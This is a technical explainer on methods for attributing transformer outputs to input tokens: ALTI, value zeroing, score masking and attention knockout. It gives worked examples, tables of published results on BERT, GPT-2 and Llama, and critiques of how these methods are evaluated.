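These shares form a matrix $C$ for each layer, and multiplying the matrices as in rollout gives each input token's share of each final vector.

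The distance has a second meaning. Since $y_i$ is the sum of all the transformed vectors,

$$y_i - T_i(x_j) = \sum_{k \neq j} T_i(x_k) + b_i$$

The right-hand side is the output with only token $j$'s term deleted. So $d_{ij}$ is the L1 length of that reduced output, and the numerator of $c_{ij}$ is the amount by which the deletion shortens the output. Deleting another token's term is the same as setting its attention weight to zero in every head after the softmax, without renormalizing. Deleting the term for the position's own token also removes the residual vector.

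A token therefore scores higher under ALTI if it makes the output longer. In the earlier example, "Anna", "Clara" and "met" supply $(3, 2)$, $(-3, 2)$ and $(0, -1)$. If "she" supplies $(1, 6)$, mostly through the residual connection, and we treat these four as the transformed vectors and ignore the constant, the output is $(1, 9)$, with an L1 length of 10.

| Token | Output without it | L1 length | Drop | ALTI share |
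|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna" | (−2, 7) | 9 | 1 | 1/8 |
| "Clara" | (4, 7) | 11 | none | 0 |
| "met" | (1, 10) | 11 | none | 0 |
| "she" | (0, 3) | 3 | 7 | 7/8 |

Deleting the term from "Anna" or the term from "Clara" moves the output by the same L1 distance, 5. Yet "Clara" gets a score of zero, because the output is longer without it. If the term from "she" were zero, deleting any of the other three would lengthen the output from 3 to 4, and the formula would divide zero by zero. This is unlikely in a real model, where the residual vector usually accounts for most of the output.

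A token's drop is at most the L1 length of its term. The two are equal when every entry of the term has the same sign as the matching entry of the output and is no larger in magnitude. Two names that supply the same vector therefore both get credit, as they do in any split with fixed weights.

Multiplying the matrices also assumes that each layer passes on a vector's sources in proportion to their shares, an assumption the split within a layer does not need. If ALTI attributes 40% of the vector at "met" to "Anna", the product gives "Anna" 40% of what "met" passes on in the next layer. But the next layer's value matrices might use only the part that came from "met" itself. And since no share is negative, the product cannot show one layer removing what an earlier layer added.

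Ali Modarressi and colleagues developed two related methods. GlobEnc (2022) uses lengths instead of distances, includes the layer normalization after the feed-forward network, and combines the layers by rollout. DecompX (2023) carries the separate vectors from layer to layer instead of multiplying shares. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) runs both methods on BERT-type models to choose which words to keep when shortening a prompt for a large language model.

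### The denominators that stay fixed

Deleting a term in these schemes leaves two denominators unchanged, the softmax's and layer normalization's. In a real removal both would change, and both changes would rescale what is left. If token $j$ disappears before the softmax, every other weight in the head grows by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha_j)$. If its part $u_j$ disappears from the sum before layer normalization, every other part is multiplied by

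$$\frac{\sigma(u)}{\sigma(u - u_j)}$$

Layer normalization's factor is usually close to 1 when $j$ is another token, because the residual vector dominates the sum, so the sum's standard deviation barely changes. The factor also applies equally to everything that remains, so apart from the learned offset it changes the output's length but not its direction. It matters most when $j$ is the position's own token, because deleting that token removes the residual vector, and real layer normalization would scale the small remainder back up to the usual standard deviation.

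When a token is removed, the softmax scales up the remaining weights by a factor that depends on the removed token's weight and differs between heads. Removing a token with a weight of 0.1 raises the other weights by 11%, while removing one with a weight of 0.8 multiplies them by five. This scales up the attention terms but not the residual vector, so it changes the balance between a position's own information and its context, and often the output's direction too. Of the two simplifications, freezing the softmax is therefore more likely to hide a token's effect.

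In GPT-2, Llama and other models that normalize before the heads, you need to hold the normalization divisor fixed only when you trace credit back to earlier layers.

Feed-forward networks raise a similar problem. Rollout and ALTI ignore them because they work on one position at a time, but they can still strengthen one token's contribution relative to another's. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) include them in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. They use integrated gradients, which add up a function's gradients along a straight path from a neutral input, here zero, to the actual one. If a unit receives the number $z_j$ from each token $j$, for a total of $S$, and outputs $g(S)$, this method gives token $j$ the amount

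$$z_j\,\frac{g(S)}{S}$$

The parts sum to the unit's output only because the ratio $g(S)/S$ is held at its observed value, like the other two denominators. Including the feed-forward networks changed the contributions moderately, with the rank correlation before and after this step averaging 0.79 in BERT and 0.85 in GPT-2. The residual connections and layer normalization around the networks weakened their effect.

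### Does ALTI find the words that matter?

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by deleting words from the input and running the model again. One measure, comprehensiveness, is the average fall in the probability of the model's answer as they remove a growing share of the tokens, highest-scoring first, up to half. A larger fall means the method found words the model relied on. The table gives results for BERT on two sentiment datasets and a verb agreement task. The integrated gradients here are computed from the model's answer back to the input.

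| Method | Short movie reviews | Long movie reviews | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

ALTI also performed best on restaurant and business reviews, and with two other BERT-type models. It also did well on the reverse test, in which the model receives only the highest-scoring tokens and should still give the same answer. Across ten copies of BERT trained from different random starting points, ALTI's scores agreed more closely than the gradient methods' scores.

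Most of the gain comes from replacing length with distance. With the same split and multiplication, ranking by length scored 0.134 on the short reviews, and ranking by Euclidean distance scored 0.300. Switching to L1 distance added only 0.017. This agrees with Cunningham and Muça Cirone's later results on direction in larger models.

ALTI found important words in this test even though it freezes the attention weights and the test let them change. But comprehensiveness is measured by removing the top-ranked tokens together. If two of them supply the same information, both disappear and the probability falls, even though removing either one alone might have had no effect. A method that missed this redundancy would not get a lower score.

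ALTI is also limited as an explanation of a particular answer, because it describes what went into the final vector but leaves out the part of the model that turns this vector into an answer. Its scores would be the same whether one asked why the model classified a review as negative or why it did not classify it as positive.

### Translation models

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) adapted ALTI to translation in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*. In the models they studied, an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder generates the translation one token at a time. Their version, ALTI+, measures how much the source sentence and the translation so far each contribute to a new token. In a German-English model, they matched words across the two languages by their contributions in the fifth of six decoder layers. This gave an alignment error rate of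 38.8, compared with 47.7 for attention weights and 41.4 for the lengths of the terms.

They then added an unknown-word token to the translation so far, which made the model produce fluent text unrelated to the source, and the source sentence's contribution fell sharply. The source contribution was also lower when a multilingual model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. They suggest that the model's output may be drifting from the source in a similar way.

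ALTI+ gives the end-of-sentence token almost no credit, although it often receives much of the decoder's attention. In almost every layer, the more attention this token received, the more the output drew on the translation so far. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the model attends to it to skip the source sentence, an effect that the token's own score doesn't reflect.

### From final vectors to predictions in language models

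Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) tied the method to particular answers in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, by taking the dot product of its final vector with a vector $U_w$ for that token $w$. The final vector is a sum of updates from every layer, so the logit is a sum too. In layer $l$, the vector at position $j$ changes the logit at position $t$ by

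$$T^{\,l}_{t}(x_j) \cdot U_w$$

This amount can be negative. ALTI-Logit divides it among the input tokens in proportion to their ALTI shares in the vector at position $j$, then adds up the results over all layers. Suppose the ALTI matrix for the first two layers equals the rollout matrix above, and in layer 3 the vector at "met" adds 2 to the logit and the vector at "Clara" adds 1. "Anna" would get 2 × 0.58 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.41 of the 3 units, "met" 1.23 and "Clara" 0.36. The method does not trace the feed-forward networks' contributions to the logit back to other tokens.

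Ferrando and colleagues compared two possible next tokens, such as "has" and "have", and checked whether ALTI-Logit gave its highest score to the word that decides between them. They measured this with mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. In GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit scored 1.0 on sentences that require the model to repeat the right one of two names, while deleting each token in turn scored 0.865. But on sentences where the earlier word "even" decides between "ever" and "also", ALTI-Logit scored 0.417, below the 0.599 reached by random scores.

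*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) applies parts of ALTI to larger models. It uses ALTI's shares within each layer but does not multiply them across layers. Instead, it works backward from the prediction, keeping only the connections whose share exceeds a threshold, and holds the attention weights fixed throughout. On one task with GPT-2 Small, this took five seconds, compared with eight minutes for an automated search based on replacing internal states, and it found most of the heads that earlier experiments had identified. It also included heads that are active on almost any text, but these disappeared when the results were compared with those for sentences that did not involve the task. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the method found heads that attend to the previous token and heads that join pieces of words.

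Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) extended ALTI-Logit to Llama 3 in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They also found an error in the 2023 tests on verb agreement, which used the first subject in a sentence as the right answer even when the verb belonged to a different subject. With the correct subjects, ALTI-Logit's score for GPT-2 Small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

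Their new dataset allowed a comparison with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also passes a logit back to the input while holding the attention weights fixed, and with AttnLRP, a variant that passes credit through the softmax as well. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the verb's subject.

| Method | Attention weights | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
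| ALTI-Logit | Fixed | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | Fixed | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | Not fixed | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |

The methods with fixed weights did better on GPT-2, and AttnLRP did better on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order reverses, since the two families of models have mostly similar components. LRP and AttnLRP make the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in how they treat attention, whereas ALTI-Logit also stops at the feed-forward networks. In the Llama examples they examined, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both the verb's subject and the marker that opens the text, while AttnLRP's scores were concentrated on the subject.

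## Value zeroing: removing what a token supplies but not its weight

ALTI and the other splits calculate each token's share from vectors the model produced in its ordinary run. Value zeroing instead runs each layer again with one token's contribution missing. Hosein Mohebbi and colleagues proposed it in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, mainly because the earlier scores left out the feed-forward network, which holds most of a layer's parameters.

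### What changes inside the layer

To score token $j$, Mohebbi and colleagues set its value vector to zero in every head of one layer and compute that layer's output again. The layer's input stays as it was in the original run, so they score each layer separately. Let $f^h(x_k)$ be token $k$'s transformed vector in head $h$, as before, and let $G$ stand for everything the layer does after adding these vectors to the residual vector $x_i$. The output at position $i$ changes from

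$$\tilde{x}_i = G\Big(x_i + \sum_k \sum_h \alpha_{ik}^{h} f^{h}(x_k)\Big)$$

to

$$\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j} = G\Big(x_i + \sum_{k \neq j} \sum_h \alpha_{ik}^{h} f^{h}(x_k)\Big)$$

The score is the cosine distance between the two outputs:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_i,\ \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j})$$

They then rescale the scores at each position to sum to 1.

Inside $G$, value zeroing only removes token $j$'s per-token terms, one from each head. Norm-based analysis measures the lengths of these same vectors, so at the head output value zeroing gives no information beyond the fixed-weight split.

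Value zeroing also does not redistribute attention, even when the rest of the layer is recomputed, because the softmax comes earlier. By contrast, in one example from *VisiPruner* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, actually removing a few image tokens with a total weight of 0.053 raised the weight on the attention sinks in the text by 0.051.

Mohebbi and colleagues kept the weights fixed because removing $x_j$ from the layer's input would change the attention pattern they wanted to study. Setting $x_j$ to zero also wouldn't fully remove the token. Its key would equal the key bias, so the softmax would still give it some weight, which would depend on that bias. Score masking avoids this problem, but it changes the pattern too, so their objection also applies to it.

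Value zeroing adds information only through $G$, which computes layer normalization with a new divisor and runs the feed-forward network on the altered vector. The new divisor probably matters less, because zeroing another token barely changes it, but the feed-forward network can make a large difference. Suppose one of its units outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, and zero otherwise. If "Anna" and "Clara" each supply 1, the unit outputs 0.5. Zeroing either name lowers the input to 1 and the output to 0, so each name accounts for the whole 0.5. A split that holds the ratio of output to input fixed, like the 2024 analysis of feed-forward networks by Kobayashi and colleagues, gives each name 0.25. Value zeroing can thus show that the unit needs both names, but its scores are not shares of a total unless they are rescaled.

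The method also leaves the residual vector in place, even when it zeroes the position's own value vector. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded from their 2021 mixing ratios that BERT mostly preserves each token's own vector. Mohebbi and colleagues object that the residual vector already contains context from earlier layers, so counting it as the token's own information understates the mixing. The objection is fair for a whole model, but the ratio was meant to describe what a single layer adds.

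### Finding the word that decides the grammar

To test their scores, Mohebbi and colleagues needed sentences in which they knew which word the model should use. They took these from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. For example, they replaced "do" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne" with a mask token and had BERT choose between "do" and "does". The choice depends on "pictures", which they call the cue word. They combined five such tasks, covering agreement between verbs and subjects, determiners and nouns, and reflexive pronouns and the words they refer to. This gave them 4,276 sentences, half for training and half for testing. BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, and 99% after they fine-tuned it on the task.

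In the first test, they measured what share of the total score at the masked position went to the cue word, and how highly the cue word ranked. In every layer, value zeroing did better than the other attention-based scores, and the results were similar for RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. Norm-based scores did much better than raw attention, but adding the residual connection and layer normalization to them made BERT appear to hardly use the cue word. Gradient-based methods identified the cue word only in the early layers.

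Cosine distance could affect this comparison because it grows roughly with the square of the angle, so turning the output by 10 degrees scores about four times as much as turning it by 5. This concentrates the score on the top tokens, which helps when the cue word is one of them. But the pattern was the same with Euclidean distance, and value zeroing also did best on ranking, which squaring does not affect. The residual connection is a more serious concern, because a method that includes it gives most of the score to the masked position itself and leaves little for the cue word. Some of value zeroing's advantage over ALTI within single layers may therefore come from leaving out the residual vector rather than from including the feed-forward network.

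For the second test, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, on each layer's vector at the masked position to predict whether the sentence needs a singular or a plural word. They compared the probe's success at each layer with the cue word's share of the score. For the third test, they blanked out one input word at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer fell. They compared these falls with each method's scores for the whole model, computed by rollout for every method in the table. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT before and after fine-tuning. In the probing columns, GlobEnc and ALTI are applied to single layers, without rollout.

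| Method | Probing, before | Probing, after | Blanking out, before | Blanking out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norm-based | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norm-based, with residual | −0.35 | −0.24 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Norm-based, with residual and layer normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
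| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing has the highest correlation in every column, but its lead over norm-based scores on probing is small for correlations calculated over just 12 layers. The probing test is also flawed. The probe improves steadily with depth because each layer passes on what earlier layers found, whereas value zeroing measures only what one layer takes from the cue word. A probe could therefore succeed at a layer that takes nothing new, and any score that rose with every layer would get a perfect correlation. The probe's sudden improvements are more informative. In the fine-tuned model, its score jumped from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9 (guessing scores 1). Value zeroing showed more use of the cue word in the same two layers.

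### Why blanking out a word gives a different ranking

Correlations of 0.26 and 0.31 are low for the best method in a comparison, but value zeroing and blanking out a word are different edits, so we shouldn't expect them to agree closely. Replacing "pictures" with an unknown-word token puts a new key and value vector in its position. The new token receives some of the attention that "pictures" received, and the rest moves to other words. From the second layer on, the other words' queries, keys and value vectors change as well. With value zeroing, none of these changes happen within the layer being scored.

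The effects of the two edits are also measured differently. Blanking out a word counts as having an effect only if it changes the choice between "do" and "does", while value zeroing counts as having one whenever the vector at the masked position changes direction, even if the verb stays the same.

Rank correlation itself explains part of the low numbers. In these sentences one word usually decides the answer. In an example with "pictures", blanking it out lowered the probability of the right verb by 0.99. The other words can have had little effect, but the correlation still depends on their order. Suppose both methods always rank the cue word first and a score orders the other tokens at random. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the average rank correlation is then

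$$\frac{3}{n+1}$$

or 0.27 for ten tokens. So a correlation near 0.3 is compatible with finding the cue word every time. It is also compatible with weak agreement across all the words, and the correlation alone cannot distinguish the two.

Combining the layers by rollout may lower the correlations further. Value zeroing also leaves out the residual vector, so multiplying its scores as they are largely omits the route by which a position keeps its own vector. Adding the identity matrix restores this route, but the route's strength has to be assumed.

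*DecompX* (2023) raises a different objection to the test, that blanking out one word at a time cannot show how words act together and so is a poor standard for judging other methods. Two words that supply the same information might both seem unimportant in the test, but value zeroing, like other measures with fixed weights, can still credit both.

Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, compared value zeroing with removal at the input on a simpler question in speech recognition. They used French words such as "livre" and "livres", which sound the same, so a model has to use another word, such as the article before the noun, to spell them correctly. In 1,000 recordings that all the models had transcribed correctly, they measured how much the vector for the ambiguous word depended on this cue. Because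 a spoken word covers about 19 audio tokens on average, they zeroed all of a word's value vectors together.

In Whisper, which has an encoder for the audio and a decoder that writes the text, the encoder made little use of the cue. The decoder mostly took it from the text it had already written. In models with only an encoder, the middle layers took it from the audio. Norm-based scores gave largely the same results, although value zeroing showed heavier use of the cue in Whisper's decoder. When Mohebbi and colleagues silenced the cue in the audio, Whisper's confidence in the right spelling barely changed, but that of the encoder-only models fell sharply. Whisper's confidence did fall when the cue was blanked out in its own text. Removing the cue from the input therefore pointed to the same sources as value zeroing, even though only value zeroing holds the attention weights fixed.

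### Criticism of the scores and their cost

*NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) repeated the cue-word test with RoBERTa on the same five BLiMP tasks. Its method applies the final part of the model, which turns a vector into a prediction, to the vector at each word. It then multiplies the score for the correct answer by the length of the word's input vector. This method gave the cue word a larger share of the score than value zeroing did in almost every layer.

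This result reflects the test as much as it reflects value zeroing. Abbasi and colleagues got even better results when they measured how strongly each word's vector predicted the word "plural". Such a score shows that the vector contains information about grammatical number, but not that the masked position used it. A method can therefore do well on cue words without measuring how information moves between tokens.

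They also tested value zeroing on movie reviews, using rollout to combine the layers, and concluded that it did not identify the words that mattered to the model's decision. They suggest that this is because rollout has weaknesses and value zeroing removes only one token at a time. For example, removing either "mediocre" or "bad" from "The movie is mediocre, maybe even bad" might leave the sentiment unchanged. Neither reason seems sufficient. ALTI combines layers by the same multiplication and did well on short movie reviews. The example fits leave-one-out better than value zeroing, because value zeroing measures the change in a vector rather than in the answer. The missing residual vector may be a better explanation, but they did not test it.

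*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes a practical drawback of value zeroing, which is that it requires many runs. A text of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 extra computations of every layer. This is comparable to leave-one-out and loses the main practical advantage of splitting the output. Researchers still use the method on smaller problems. *Listening or Reading?* (2025), for example, adds up the scores over whole parts of the input to compare how much a speech translation model relies on the audio, the transcript and the translation so far.

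### When several words give the same answer

In BLiMP sentences, one word decides the answer, but ordinary texts often repeat the information. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi used value zeroing to find out which source a model draws on in such texts (*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, 2024). They had BERT and GPT-2 predict the last pronoun in biographies from Wikipedia. One text introduces Ron Masak as an American actor and begins its next sentence with "He". The "his" later in that sentence has four cues: the first name, the last name, "actor" and "He".

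They grouped the texts by number of cues, from two to six, with 287 test texts in each group, and analyzed texts for which the model predicted the right pronoun. BERT relied mostly on the first cues, starting in its middle layers, and fine-tuning made the first cue dominant. GPT-2 relied mostly on the last cues, most strongly near its final layers. Replacing the names with "he" or "she" did not change either pattern, so BERT's reliance on the first cues was due to their position rather than to the use of names. For BERT, norm-based scores gave consistent results, while raw attention and rollout showed no clear pattern.

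Value zeroing shows what enters the vector at the pronoun's position, but not whether the model uses it to choose the pronoun. Amirzadeh and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment. They rewrote each text with the opposite gender, saved the value vectors, and inserted them into the original run for one token and one layer at a time. If the model relied on "actor", giving that word the value vector of "actress" should make "his" less likely. The results mostly matched those from value zeroing. Changing the first cue had the largest effect in BERT, while changing later cues had the largest effect in GPT-2.

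The exception was GPT-2 on texts with only two cues, the first and last name. There the first name affected the prediction more, although later cues had higher value-zeroing scores. This makes sense because a last name seldom indicates gender, so it could contribute a lot to GPT-2's computation and still provide little information about which pronoun to use.

Both experiments keep the attention weights fixed in the layer they edit. The second also replaces a cue with contrary information instead of removing it, so "actress" conflicts with "Ron" and "He". The results show that BERT draws mainly on the first cue when all the cues are present. If that cue were missing, its weight would pass to the remaining tokens, and BERT might get the same information from one of the other cues.

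## Removing a token before the softmax, so that its weight passes to the others

Score masking removes a token before the softmax, so that its weight passes to the others. Researchers who prefer this method want to know what a head would have done if the token had been unavailable. A head that could not attend to "Anna" would still have to divide all of its attention among the remaining tokens. On this view, measures that hold the weights fixed leave out part of the difference that "Anna" makes.

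### The head output without the token

Let $Z$ be the softmax denominator, the sum of $e^{s_k}$ over all source tokens. Token $j$ accounts for a share $\alpha_j$ of it. Removing the token lowers the denominator to $(1-\alpha_j)Z$ and leaves the other numerators alone, so the weight of each remaining token $k$ becomes

$$\frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_j}$$

The competitor mean is the average of the remaining value vectors under these weights:

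$$o_{-j} = \sum_{k \neq j} \frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_j}\, v_k = \frac{o - \alpha_j v_j}{1-\alpha_j}$$

*PeekKV* (2026) proves this for a language model that discards a token's stored key and value vectors. The division is safe for any earlier token because the current position always receives some weight, which keeps $\alpha_j$ below 1.

Rearranging gives $o = \alpha_j v_j + (1-\alpha_j)\,o_{-j}$. Subtracting $o_{-j}$ from both sides gives the removal effect:

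$$o - o_{-j} = \alpha_j\,(v_j - o_{-j}) = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(v_j - o)$$

The second form follows because $v_j - o$ equals $(1-\alpha_j)(v_j - o_{-j})$. Removing a token therefore changes the head's output only to the extent that the token's value vector differs from the weighted average of the others.

The second form contains only quantities from the model's ordinary run, so for a single head the removal effect takes no more computation than the per-token term. *CAOTE* (2025) uses the length of this vector to choose which stored tokens a model can discard, and *ValueDiff* (2026) derives the same expression.

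Keeping every weight and replacing $v_j$ with $o_{-j}$ also gives the masked output. Value zeroing keeps the weights too, but replaces $v_j$ with zero, which gives $(1-\alpha_j)\,o_{-j}$. Within one head, the two outputs therefore point in the same direction and differ only in length.

### The gap between the two measures

The per-token term exceeds the removal effect by

$$\alpha_j v_j - (o - o_{-j}) = \alpha_j\,o_{-j}$$

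This is what the other tokens supply with the weight they take over. Dividing its length by the length of the per-token term gives the relative gap:

$$\frac{\lVert \alpha_j\,o_{-j} \rVert}{\lVert \alpha_j v_j \rVert} = \frac{\lVert o_{-j} \rVert}{\lVert v_j \rVert}$$

The attention weight cancels out of the relative gap, so the two measures can differ by a large percentage even when the weight is small. If a token's value vector equals the competitor mean, its removal effect is zero and the relative gap is 100%, whether its weight is 0.5 or 0.001. The absolute gap shrinks with the weight, and for one token with a weight of 0.001 it hardly matters. But in a long text nearly every token has a small weight, and the ranking of these tokens depends on the relative gaps.

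The measures agree closely when $v_j$ is much longer than the competitor mean. This happens if the other value vectors mostly cancel, or if much of the remaining weight lies on a token with a short value vector. Close agreement is less likely if the value vectors share a direction. The mean of many unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.2 has a length of about 0.45. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found roughly this cosine among later tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, so the measures would differ substantially without the first token's weight.

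A token's term in the split and the effect of removing it can have opposite signs. Suppose that moving the head's output in some direction makes a particular next word more likely. "Anna" has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 1 in that direction, and the other tokens' values average 3. The output is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6. The term from "Anna" is +0.2, but without "Anna" the output would be 3, so the removal effect is 2.6 − 3 = −0.4. Similarly, a pupil with a low mark adds to the class total but lowers the class average.

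In the direction of the head output itself, the sign depends on a simple comparison. If $c_j$ is the token's contribution weight, then

$$\frac{(o - o_{-j}) \cdot o}{\lVert o \rVert^2} = \frac{c_j - \alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}$$

Removing a token weakens the output in its original direction only if the token's contribution weight is larger than its attention weight. For example, a token with an attention weight of 0.2 and a contribution weight of 0.1 contributes positively to the output, but removing it makes the output stronger in that direction.

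### An example with three tokens

Suppose a head has three source tokens with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and value vectors $(0, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. The head output is $(0.6, 0.2)$.

| Token | Per-token term | Output after removal | Removal effect | Length of term | Length of removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | (−0.9, −0.3) | 0 | 0.95 |
| Second | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.29) | (0.6, −0.09) | 0.6 | 0.61 |
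| Third | (0, 0.2) | (0.67, 0) | (−0.07, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.21 |

The first token holds 60% of the weight but adds nothing to the output, so its term is the shortest. Removing it before the softmax multiplies the other weights by 2.5, which makes the output 2.5 times as long without changing its direction. No other token has as large a removal effect.

For the other two tokens the measures nearly agree, because most of the weight removed from them passes to the first token, which adds nothing to the output. The relative gap is 14% for the second token and 33% for the third, which has the smaller weight. In both cases the gap is at right angles to the term, so the lengths differ by less than these percentages. The third token has a contribution weight of 0.1, equal to its attention weight. Removing it turns the output but leaves the component along the output's original direction unchanged.

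Removal effects do not generally add up to the head's output, so they are not shares of it. The three in the table sum to about $(-0.37, -0.19)$, while the output is $(0.6, 0.2)$. In any head, multiplying each removal effect by $1-\alpha_j$ and adding the results gives exactly zero, because the value vectors' deviations from their weighted average cancel when weighted by attention. So if some tokens have a positive removal effect in a given direction, others must have a negative one.

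### Removing sentences from a text classifier

Researchers used this edit on other kinds of attention networks before they applied it to large language models. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the parts of a document that determine a classifier's decision. Their main models used one layer of attention to combine the words of each sentence, and a second to combine the sentences into one vector for the document. A linear layer turned this vector into scores for five or ten classes, which were question topics or review ratings.

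Serrano and Smith set a sentence's weight in the last attention layer to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, which is equivalent to masking the sentence's score before the softmax. They rescaled because the document vector would otherwise shrink toward zero, as it never did during training. Only a linear layer follows this attention layer, so multiplying the removal effect by the linear layer's matrix gives the exact change in the class scores.

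They compared removing the sentence with the highest weight to removing a random one. Removing the highest-weighted sentence usually changed the predicted probabilities more, and in most of the exceptions the two sentences had nearly equal weights. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect. With the most common type of encoder they used, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the predicted class for only 9% to 14% of documents, although these models typically attend to ten or fewer sentences.

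Serrano and Smith suggest that a document often contains several sentences that support the same class. The formula for the removal effect fits this explanation. If the sentences have similar vectors, $v_j$ is close to $o$, and removing even a heavily weighted sentence changes little.

They then removed items one after another until the predicted class changed, which tests sets of tokens rather than single ones. The class often changed after fewer removals when they ranked items by how sensitive the decision was to each weight than when they ranked them by the weights themselves. In every model that used context to build its word or sentence vectors, the sensitivity ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the weight ranking did. These results are strong evidence against treating a high attention weight as proof of importance, at least in classifiers of this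 kind. They did not test transformers, and checking only for a change of class misses smaller effects.

### Attention knockout in language models

Many layers usually follow the edited one. In their knockout experiments, Geva and colleagues masked attention scores in every head across a window of layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts for a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J, keeping only those that the model completed correctly.

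Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject, which had the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. They also blocked it from attending to the non-subject tokens, which reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45% when done in earlier layers. They conclude that information about the relation, such as "is owned by", reaches the last position before information about the subject. They found the same sequence in prompts that arrange the subject and relation differently.

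They also examined what the heads add at the last position. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the combined output of the heads in at least one layer favored the model's final answer over every other token. This fell to 30.2% when they blocked the subject and to 31.5% when they blocked everything except the subject. It was 44.4% when the last position could attend only to itself and the last subject token, and zero when it could attend only to the first token of the prompt, which then received all the weight.

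These drops can come both from losing the blocked tokens' vectors and from the head giving more weight to the tokens that remain. Geva and colleagues remark that value zeroing has the same blocking effect as their method, and it stops the same vectors from reaching the last position. However, only masking scales up the rest of each head's output, which can change the direction of the layer's output. Running both edits would help separate the effect of losing a token's vector from that of redistributing its weight.

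Descriptions of knockout often omit this redistribution. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) studies a single learned vector from which Llama 3.1 8B reconstructs a whole text. In certain layers, this vector receives 20% to 60% of the attention. To test whether that attention matters, the paper masks the vector in one layer at a time, then in growing ranges of layers. Removing a token with that share of the attention multiplies every other weight in the head by between 1.25 and 2.5, but the paper describes the edit as leaving all other computation intact.

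Redistribution also makes it harder to interpret an improvement. *Back to the Question* (2026) blocks attention to distracting images and counts how many of a model's errors this corrects. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) blocks whole regions of a prompt in windows of five layers. When the correct answer becomes more likely, the study concludes that the mask has removed a competing signal. But the region could also have supported the answer while taking weight from tokens that supported it more strongly. Value zeroing would help tell these cases apart, because if the region supported the answer, removing that support without redistributing its weight should usually make the answer less likely.

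### Turning a score down, and scaling a weight up

*AtMan* weakens a token instead of removing it, multiplying the token's scores by 0.1 before the softmax in every head and layer and for every query. It does this for each input token in turn and records how much less likely the model's answer becomes. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", it measures the loss on the continuation "fries", which is higher when the model gives the word a lower probability. The loss is 1.72 in the ordinary run, and suppressing "burgers" has the largest effect of any token.

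Multiplying a token's score by a constant is a less consistent edit than score masking, because the effect depends on the score's sign. Multiplying a score of 4 by 0.1 divides the token's softmax numerator by about 37, but multiplying a score of −4 by 0.1 makes the numerator about 37 times larger. Adding a constant to the score avoids this problem. *Mask2Cause* shows, for its own mask, that adding the logarithm of a number to a score multiplies the numerator by that number. Adding $\log 0.1$ would therefore divide the numerator by 10, whatever the sign of the score.

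*AtMan* still did well in tests that compared its scores with human annotations. On the question-answering dataset where it far outperformed rollout, it beat the best gradient-based method by only one point of mean average precision. When the task was to find the part of a picture showing a named object, it scored 65.5 against 60.5. When the method suppresses an image patch, it also suppresses patches with similar vectors, since neighboring patches often show the same object. Masking tokens completely gave worse results. As with word alignment, agreement with human annotations does not show that the model relied on these words or image regions.

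Another group of studies changes attention weights after the softmax without then rescaling them. Ortu and colleagues introduced this version in 2024 for prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where a model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". Certain heads attend to "Google" and make the model less likely to repeat it. Multiplying the weight these heads give to "Google" by 5 made "Apple" a more common answer.

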